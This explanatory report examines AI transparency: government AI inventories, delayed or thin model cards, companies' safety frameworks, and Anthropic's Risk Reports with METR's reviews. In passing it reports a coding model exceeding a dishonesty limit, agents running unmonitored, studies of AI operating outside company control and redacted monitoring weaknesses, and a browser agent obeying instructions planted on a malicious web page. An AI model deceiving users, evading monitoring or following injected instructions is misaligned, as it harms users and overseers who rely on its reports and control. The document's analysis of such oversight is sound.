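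A completion rate can be misleading because it rises when an agency decides that unassessed systems aren't high-impact. Suppose an agency has assessed six of its ten high-impact systems, or 60%. If it then decides that three of the unassessed systems aren't high-impact, its rate rises to six out of seven, or 86%, without any new assessments.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement avoided the requirements another way, by moving a tool that captures and analyses license plates back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a system if the pilot is small and short. The Department of Homeland Security had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. FedScoop reported that the agency gave no reason for the change and deleted the entry's information about safeguards. Those fields had all read "in-progress", so the public lost little information beyond the evidence that the agency had not finished.

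The public may not learn much even from a complete entry. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026), the descriptions are typically a single sentence, and agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. Australia has had similar trouble with a simpler requirement. It made AI transparency statements mandatory for federal agencies in February 2025, and a year later ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or uninformative.

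### What companies keep private

There is no public completion rate for companies' AI impact assessments. Microsoft is more open than most companies. Its internal rules call for an impact assessment of AI systems, and it has published the blank form and a guide to filling it in. Its annual report on responsible AI also includes some figures on internal reviews. But Microsoft keeps the completed forms internal, and a count of reviews can't show what share of its systems went through the process as intended.

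Meta is a rare case in which outsiders know that a company finished an assessment and withheld most of it. In 2020 the company, then called Facebook, commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to examine its effects on human rights in India, where critics accused it of letting hate speech against Muslims spread. The study covered Meta's platforms as a whole rather than one AI system, but software decides much of what their users see. In July 2022 Meta published a summary of a few pages in a broader human rights report and said it had no plans to release the rest.

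In its defence, Meta cited the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say that a company's disclosures should not put affected people or staff at risk. This is a serious concern when activists and journalists have spoken to the assessors about violence and the government. Human Rights Watch and Indian diaspora groups replied that the summary was selective and did little to explain Meta's part in spreading hate speech. The summary also noted complaints that Meta's content moderation was biased, but the assessors reached no conclusion on them.

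Safety is a good reason to remove names and identifying details, but a less convincing one for withholding almost everything, especially since Facebook published a full assessment of its role in Myanmar in 2018, when the dangers to local people were at least as obvious. Without the full India report, though, outsiders can't tell how much Meta could have released safely.

AI researchers have faced a similar requirement, but with much more openness. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering benefits and harms. The statements appeared in the published papers, so anyone could check who had written one.

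The requirement was easy to meet, because authors who thought the question didn't apply to their work could say so. Priyanka Nanayakkara and two colleagues at Northwestern University analyzed 300 of the statements and found that they varied widely in specificity. Some described particular harms to particular groups, while others made general remarks about benefits to society. The conference dropped the separate statement in 2021 and moved the question into a checklist.

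## Do leading AI companies publish a safety report with each new model?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish a safety report, called a model card or system card, at least for the models they promote as their best. But some of these reports have come out weeks after the model, and each company decides which releases need one. There is less evidence about other developers.

### What sixteen companies could show

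In August 2025 Wang and colleagues published scores for the 16 companies that made the White House commitments. They took the wording of their 30 indicators from the commitments and the scoring method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a ranking of AI developers. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, backing each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence by the end of 2024.

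The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple did worst, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average slightly overstates how well the companies did. Four of the 30 indicators are about marking AI-generated sound and images, for instance with a watermark. Eight of the companies made no models that produce either, but got full marks on all four. Without those 32 points, the average falls to 50%.

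Seven of the indicators cover the sixth commitment, on public reporting, and companies scored an average of 64% on them. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, and all except Apple listed uses to avoid. Only seven discussed risks to society, and only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations.

Anthropic was the only company to get all seven points. OpenAI scored high overall but did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations. To earn it, a company had to describe weaknesses of its own model, not just of AI in general.

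Early signatories did better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. The gap was wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

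All six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. So the date of signing probably matters less than being the kind of large developer that joins the Forum. Membership also raised scores directly, because it was the main way to get the point for sharing information about risks, but that point accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the 33-point gap.

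For indicators about a particular model, Wang and colleagues assessed each company's flagship at the end of 2024, so their scores can't show whether the next model came with a report. Google, for example, got six of the seven points for public reporting, but less than three months after the cut-off it released a new flagship without any report.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no model card. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that the announcement didn't contain the word "safety" and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

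On 2 April a spokesperson told reporters that Google had tested its latest AI model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published the report a week later. Google also did not tell them whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model.

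Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in mid-April, three weeks after the model, and was six pages long. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager". He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have a new policy of holding back results until the model was available to every user. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a more detailed technical report later.

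The missing information included a warning about cyberattacks. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in the version updated on 9 May, reports the results of Google's tests for dangerous abilities. The model had reached none of Google's "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. But its ability to help people carry out cyberattacks had reached an alert threshold, which Google sets well below the critical level as an early warning. Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. People had been using the model for at least three weeks, and possibly more than six, before they could read these results.

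The longer technical report came out in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). In late August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay, the thin model card and Google's silence about government testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and that Gemini 2.5 had been checked by outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, which reporters had asked about in April.

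Google's labels suggest another defence. In the May card, Google calls the March version "Experimental" and says it publishes a detailed report once per model family, after general release. Google's spokespeople did not argue outright that an experimental model needs no report in the statements quoted in the three Fortune articles, but the policy amounts to much the same thing. Google had earlier called the same version "Preview", according to a footnote in the card.

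Google's delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card defeated the card's purpose more clearly than it broke the wording of the White House or Seoul commitments. The White House commitment covered significant public releases of models more powerful than any on the market, and Google marketed Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model. The label "experimental" also fit poorly, since Google was offering the model widely to American college students. But neither text set a deadline for reports on individual models, so Google could argue that a card published three weeks after release still counted.

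Like Google, OpenAI and Meta fell short that spring. OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, weeks before publishing a system card for it. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's.

### Who decides that a release is new?

Governments did not define the important terms in these commitments, including what counts as a public release. A company can therefore delay or avoid a report by choosing how to describe the model.

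The lawmakers' letter asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, so that a "preview" label couldn't delay the report. Google's practice has since moved in that direction. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu introduced Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in *Gemini 3 による知性の新時代*, the Japanese version of Google's announcement. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and its separate report on dangerous abilities, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), are both dated November 2025, the month of the launch.

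A developer can also say that a model isn't advanced enough to need a report. OpenAI gave this reason for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, calling it "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. This fits the White House wording of July 2023. But GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model that OpenAI's tests had linked to some risks, though none serious enough to block its release. Without a report, outsiders can't tell how much closer GPT-4.1 came to the level of risk that would block release.

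Google's policy of one detailed report per model family raises a similar problem. As Bankston pointed out, developers often adapt a model for a particular job, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the adapted version can behave very differently from the original. A single report on the family might not cover the adapted version.

Companies have a reasonable technical case for not testing every update from scratch. Google sets its alert thresholds low so that, if a model stays below one, the company can assume that any models it builds before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. When it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it reran only some of the cyberattack tests, because the March version had set off an alert in that area. For weapons, AI research and deception, it relied on the March results.

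Relying on tests of an earlier model works if abilities grow gradually between tests. Google had used the same reasoning for Gemini 2.5, writing that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google was right, but 2.5 still triggered the cyber alert. The approach is much harder to defend when an update brings a sudden jump in ability.

### The Deep Think dispute

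On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends extra computing power on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* explains how it measured performance in subjects such as maths, coding and physics. Critics who looked for safety results found none.

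In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any for Deep Think. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run more safety tests and that the results supported the release.

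On 19 February Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a model card for it. It became clear that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Gallagher concludes that for seven days people were apparently using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed them to its predecessor's tests. According to the blogger Zvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its first statement but maintained that the framework didn't strictly require new tests. Google said it had run some anyway and would share them soon.

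Before the correction, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the critics were focusing on the wrong issue, because a model's performance now depends heavily on how much computing power it uses to answer a question. If Deep Think was just Gemini 3 Pro with more computing power, anyone willing to pay could already have built something similar, or better. He thought companies should test each model with a large budget, say $1,000 per task, before releasing it. A new mode that only uses more computing power would then rarely reveal anything new about safety.

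Brown's argument is a good one for better tests, but it does little to excuse the missing report. Zvi answered that if outsiders could match Google's setup, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, and if they couldn't, the setup needed its own tests. He added that making an expensive method easy to use also helps people who want to misuse it. Brown's premise was also wrong, because the underlying model was new.

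Google had already published a separate model card for an earlier version of the same mode, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, in August 2025.

When Google published its results, it reported that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for the extra cost. So there is no sign that the release put anyone in danger. But for a week before that, people had to rely on what Google had told them, and part of it was false.

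### The record since spring 2025

The table lists releases for which at least part of the record is clear. "Not checked" means this comparison did not cover that item, so a report may or may not exist.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Gap | Tests for dangerous abilities reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks | Yes, by 9 May |
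| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None planned | No report | No |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | A day at most | Not checked |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Not checked | Published, date not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | November 2025 | Same month | Yes, in a separate report |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google) | 12 February 2026 | None at release; card for the underlying model a week later | 7 days | In summary |
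| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | With the release | None | In summary |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Restored 1 July 2026 after a government restriction | Published, date not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026, after a limited preview | Published, date not checked | Not checked | Yes, for the August update |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, the former xAI) | July 2026 | None at release, according to the Midas Project | Not checked | Not checked |
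| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Not checked | 3 September 2026 | Not checked | Yes |
| Flagships from Meta, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The table can't be used to calculate how often companies across the industry publish a safety report with each new model, because it has too many gaps and over-represents the companies that publish most. Google's rows are the most complete, and Google has become faster, publishing its report three weeks after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro but with no delay for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

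Publishing faster may have made the documentation less detailed. Google DeepMind now puts full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards. In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google reported that it had run its tests for dangerous abilities and that the model had set off no new alerts, but it gave only a brief summary of the results. Zvi thought this level of detail was much better than nothing but still unacceptable for a model that might be among the best in the world.

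OpenAI has become more willing to document small changes. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and another for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, OpenAI checked the new versions against its danger thresholds and referred readers to the original card for the safeguards. An addendum like this is a sensible way to handle minor updates, because the company doesn't have to write a full report each time and users can see what it retested. OpenAI could have skipped some of these addenda under the reasoning it used for GPT-4.1.

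A model's release date can also be ambiguous, as it was for GPT-5.6. OpenAI first limited the model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request and opened it to the public about two weeks later, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*. Someone could measure the delay before a report from either date. The limited stage was still useful, because the UK AI Security Institute found ways around the model's cyber safeguards within hours, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release.

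The US government restricted access to Fable 5 after Anthropic had released it, and the company restored access worldwide on 1 July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

The newsletter also covered the Midas Project's complaint about Grok 4.5, which alleged, among other things, that SpaceXAI may have broken California law. Grok 4.5 launched in the same week as the public release of GPT-5.6. It was generally less capable than the leading models, but it was not an obscure release, since it ranked second on one coding benchmark.

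### What the reports contain

Reports on rival models can be hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined the documents for five leading models from 2025. xAI's material on Grok 4.1 focused on refusing harmful requests and resisting attacks, while Meta's on Llama 4 gave more space to its environmental footprint and technical details. OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluations, including test attacks by several outside organisations. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 had the broadest coverage of how the whole system behaves, including as an agent.

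Some published results are also uninformative. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledged that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard test for forbidden content, so the scores no longer revealed small changes in safety. It had built a harder test and planned to stop publishing results from the old one. A company that kept reporting the easy test would publish more results, but readers would learn very little from the extra ones.

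Many products built on these models have no report of their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI agents, which are products that can carry out a series of actions, such as filling in web forms or editing files, with little supervision. It looked for public information about each agent in 45 categories, eight of them about safety. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) were blank.

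For 25 of the 30 agents, developers had published no results from their own safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper gives the number as two.) Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus each had information in only one.

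The underlying models may have been tested even where an agent's entry is blank. Most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers publish safety reports, but Staufer and colleagues deliberately counted only information about the agent itself. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, though only four companies sent substantial comments.

Still, a report on the model can't cover all of an agent's risks, because some depend on the tools and permissions the agent's developer gives it. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that acts for its user with very little supervision. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet would treat instructions on a malicious web page as commands. Perplexity had published research on defending against this kind of attack, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself.

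Documentation for image and video generators also has gaps. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, checked the documentation for 14 widely used generators. Several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card. Among those that did, only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse material. The researchers warn that missing documentation doesn't prove that safeguards are missing, but every developer of an image generator knows about the risk of abuse material.

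### What outsiders can and can't fill in

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of release reports, examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers. It looked for seven topics related to AI's effects on society: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Each topic got a score of 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result without much explanation, or 3 for enough detail to understand what was done.

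Developers averaged 0.77, while outside evaluators averaged 2.64. In the same paper's quarterly figures, release reports alone averaged about 0.56, so the 0.77 probably includes material developers published later.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by topic, so a paper on bias got into the sample because it evaluated bias. Release reports were included regardless of which topics they covered, and got a zero for every topic they skipped. The comparison is good evidence that developers cover these topics poorly, but weaker evidence that outsiders would do better if they had to write the whole report.

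A long safety report can still leave out most of these topics. Anthropic's system cards are among the longest in the industry, but the company averaged only 0.51, compared with 1.30 for Google and 1.18 for Meta, and scored zero on environmental costs. Anthropic puts most of its effort into dangerous abilities and the model's behaviour, which this study didn't score.

Reporting on environmental impact has declined sharply. The average score was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. The first figure comes from only four models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive models from the same developer. They report a decline for bias as well, and Meta's latest release mentions bias only vaguely, though the company used to cover it well. The overall trend for bias is less clear, because the average fell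 from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the next quarter.

Outside researchers can make up for some of this, since anyone with access to a model can test it for bias. But they can't find out how much electricity a company used to train it, or what it paid the people who labelled the data, unless the company tells them. Only 8% of developers' reports included anything about those workers.

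## Do companies publish the safety frameworks they promised and report against them?

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework. Nearly all 12 did so by the February 2025 deadline or within weeks of it, and most of the companies that missed the deadline still have not published one. Reports on what a company did under its framework are rarer. Anthropic has started to publish one about twice a year, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI report on one model at a time.

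### Who met the deadline

This is how the 20 signatories did:

| Companies | Signed | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | May 2024 | Out before the Seoul summit |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | May 2024 | Out by the deadline |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft by the deadline, full version in August 2025 |
| Magic, Nvidia | February 2025 | Out by March 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | May 2024 | A different kind of document |
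| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | May 2024 | None |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | February 2025 | None |

METR's list of twelve companies did not change between March and December 2025. The 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, lists the same six companies as having published no framework. The summit seems to have worked as a deadline for companies that were already writing a framework. The others apparently felt little pressure to catch up once it had passed.

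Some of the six have better excuses than others. 01.AI and MiniMax signed only days before the deadline. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, so it may not have a frontier model to write rules for. Mistral and Zhipu still train large models and have had two and a half years to publish a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, so these figures don't count them as failures.

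Some published frameworks also lack elements the companies promised at Seoul, which included risk thresholds and a readiness to halt. Of the twelve frameworks, METR found that nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Matching the company names across these counts shows that only six have all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They make up 30% of the signatories, half the share that published a framework.

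Cohere's framework has none of the three. It focuses on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, and explicitly excludes nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because Cohere considers research on these dangers still immature. That view is defensible, but Cohere had signed a commitment about severe risks.

### xAI's moving limits

xAI met the deadline with a placeholder, a draft that did at least include specific capability thresholds.

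In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of a company not following through, because xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They also point out that Grok 4 exceeded the draft framework's thresholds in cyberattack tests.

The fuller version came out in August without those thresholds. xAI may have had a technical reason to drop them, since tests of cyber skills go out of date quickly and a threshold that harmless models can cross isn't much use. But a company that removes a limit weeks after its own model exceeded it should explain the change.

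The August version included a limit on dishonesty. Shortly afterwards, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose dishonesty score was above the limit. xAI said the limit did not apply to this model.

The reply has some merit, because a chatbot that lies to someone asking for advice is a different problem from a coding tool that does badly on the same test. But programmers need honesty too, for instance when a model tells them it has fixed a bug. An exemption would also be much easier to accept if the company had written it into the framework before seeing the score.

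xAI had left itself plenty of room in any case. It describes the framework's thresholds, metrics and procedures as ones that it "may utilize". By METR's tally, the framework has no conditions for halting development, no schedule for tests, and no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, because a yes-or-no tally doesn't measure how firm a threshold is.

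### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For each criterion, a company got a mark from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), with 50% for decent information with important gaps. Companies got lower marks for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 marks, so a company that disagrees can argue about a particular sentence.

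The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. The last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

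| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

Governance has the largest gap between what companies typically promise and what at least one of them already does. The median mark for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies got zero for involving internal auditors. These measures are easy to promise compared with solving a research problem, and other industries have used them for decades.

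Risk analysis looks harder to improve by copying other companies. OpenAI's score already equals the combined score, so copying its rivals would not raise it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues wanted something like a maximum number of deaths from biological weapons, or at least a described scenario, but companies tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Without a clearer limit, it is difficult to show that a company has exceeded its tolerance or quietly raised it.

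Almost no company committed to looking for kinds of danger nobody has thought of yet. Meta and xAI scored highest on describing how a known danger might turn into a catastrophe, at 41% and 31%. No company gave its scenarios a probability or a severity score.

The 18% median is less informative than it looks. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and it comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote this study. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and the published reasons make favouritism easier to spot, but it would have been better if someone else had graded that framework.

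The scores also cover only what is in the frameworks, so a company can do well on Stelling and colleagues' scale by writing detailed promises, even if it ignores them. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% on that scale, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Still, the ranking agrees quite well with METR's simpler tally. The six frameworks that contain all nine of METR's elements have the six highest scores, although Amazon ties with Microsoft for sixth place. Those six scores range from 18% to 34%, so a framework can contain all nine elements and still commit the company to very little.

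Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies weakened their commitments or made them less specific when revising their frameworks, without clearly justifying the changes. Revisions are sometimes sensible, such as when a company learns that a test doesn't work. But unless the company publishes a list of changes with reasons, outsiders have trouble telling whether a revision improves the framework or weakens it. Several companies also measure risk relative to what competitors have released, so one company's lower standards could become a reason for the others to lower theirs.

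The study's top score is out of date because it applies to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Three ways of reporting

With so much discretion in the frameworks, a reader who wants to know what a company does with them needs an implementation report. The Seoul text set no schedule for these, and the three best-documented companies have chosen different ones:

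| Company | Form of report | Promised timing | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report covering the company's models together | Every three to six months | 24 February and 14 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Framework report on one model, or a summary in its model card | No fixed interval | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025; Gemini 3.1 Pro (summary), February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Results in the system card for each model | No fixed interval | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |

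Reporting with each release informs users in time, but a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time the model could write the company's code or run its experiments, and nothing would prompt a report.

Anthropic's reports cover some of these models, including the unreleased one in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). For the other companies, the closest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside the company's control. All four companies took part, but METR wrote the report, and the assessment covered a single month.

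Before making a regular commitment, Anthropic published a trial report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the danger that the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. They published two reviews alongside the report, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR. METR based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on both redacted and unredacted drafts, and agreed that the risk was low.

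When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it committed to publishing Risk Reports regularly. It published the second one ten days before the six-month deadline. The report assesses models as of 15 July, so the assessment was already a month old when it was published.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) opens with the rules that had changed since February. Anthropic set new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changed what it redacts. This list is close to the change log that Stelling and colleagues asked for. Because the thresholds changed, readers can't simply compare the February and August findings on those two dangers.

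The August report isn't flattering to Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its security aspects, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model with the wrong goals does serious damage while doing important work, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, and retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders couldn't have spotted that gap from the February report because Anthropic itself hadn't noticed it.

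Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also admitted to training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and to once letting unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources run without restrictions. He thinks the company revealed a lot that it did not have to. A company that wanted the report purely as advertising would have left these incidents out.

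### What METR saw that the public did not

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, usually with access to non-public material. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

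Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of 16 people, where one answer is more than 6% of the total. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research.

METR nevertheless agreed with the rating, mostly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It published this review on 8 May, ten weeks after the report, and expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

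METR reached a similar verdict on the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, the reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

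Anthropic built its case from eight claims, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Several others concern whether the models are misaligned and whether the company would catch the damage in time. As models improve, the first claim will get harder to defend, and in later reports Anthropic will have to rely more on the others, which METR found less convincing.

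METR's reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these lowered their opinion of how well Anthropic monitors its models. Someone who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than METR did.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how its monitoring fails could help someone get around it. But weaknesses are more dangerous to publish than strengths, so even a company that redacts only what it should will tend to publish a version that is more reassuring than the full one. Readers should probably assume that the safeguards are somewhat worse than they look, especially where a passage about security is missing.

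How much redaction weakens a report will vary. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, it knew of no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Readers can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether the missing information matters, so they need someone who has seen both versions and is free to tell them.

The October review had weak terms on that last point. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and they changed only some wording and minor points, not their conclusions. They based the review solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence but couldn't check whether the evidence was right.

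By then Anthropic had announced a more open arrangement. An article in Japanese by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that on 15 October the company began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. They also got company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

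METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, drew on the August report, a private version of it, and extensive internal data that Anthropic shared. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In an assessment published alongside the review, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) regretted, in a commentary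 on the assessment titled *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic had redacted part of the discussion of what might slow this down.

Greater access doesn't solve every problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. METR's staff can check whether Anthropic counted its survey answers correctly, but deciding whether a risk is "low" or "very low" still depends on judgement.

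Outside reviews also take time. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out 16 weeks later.

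## What does a company gain and lose by publishing?

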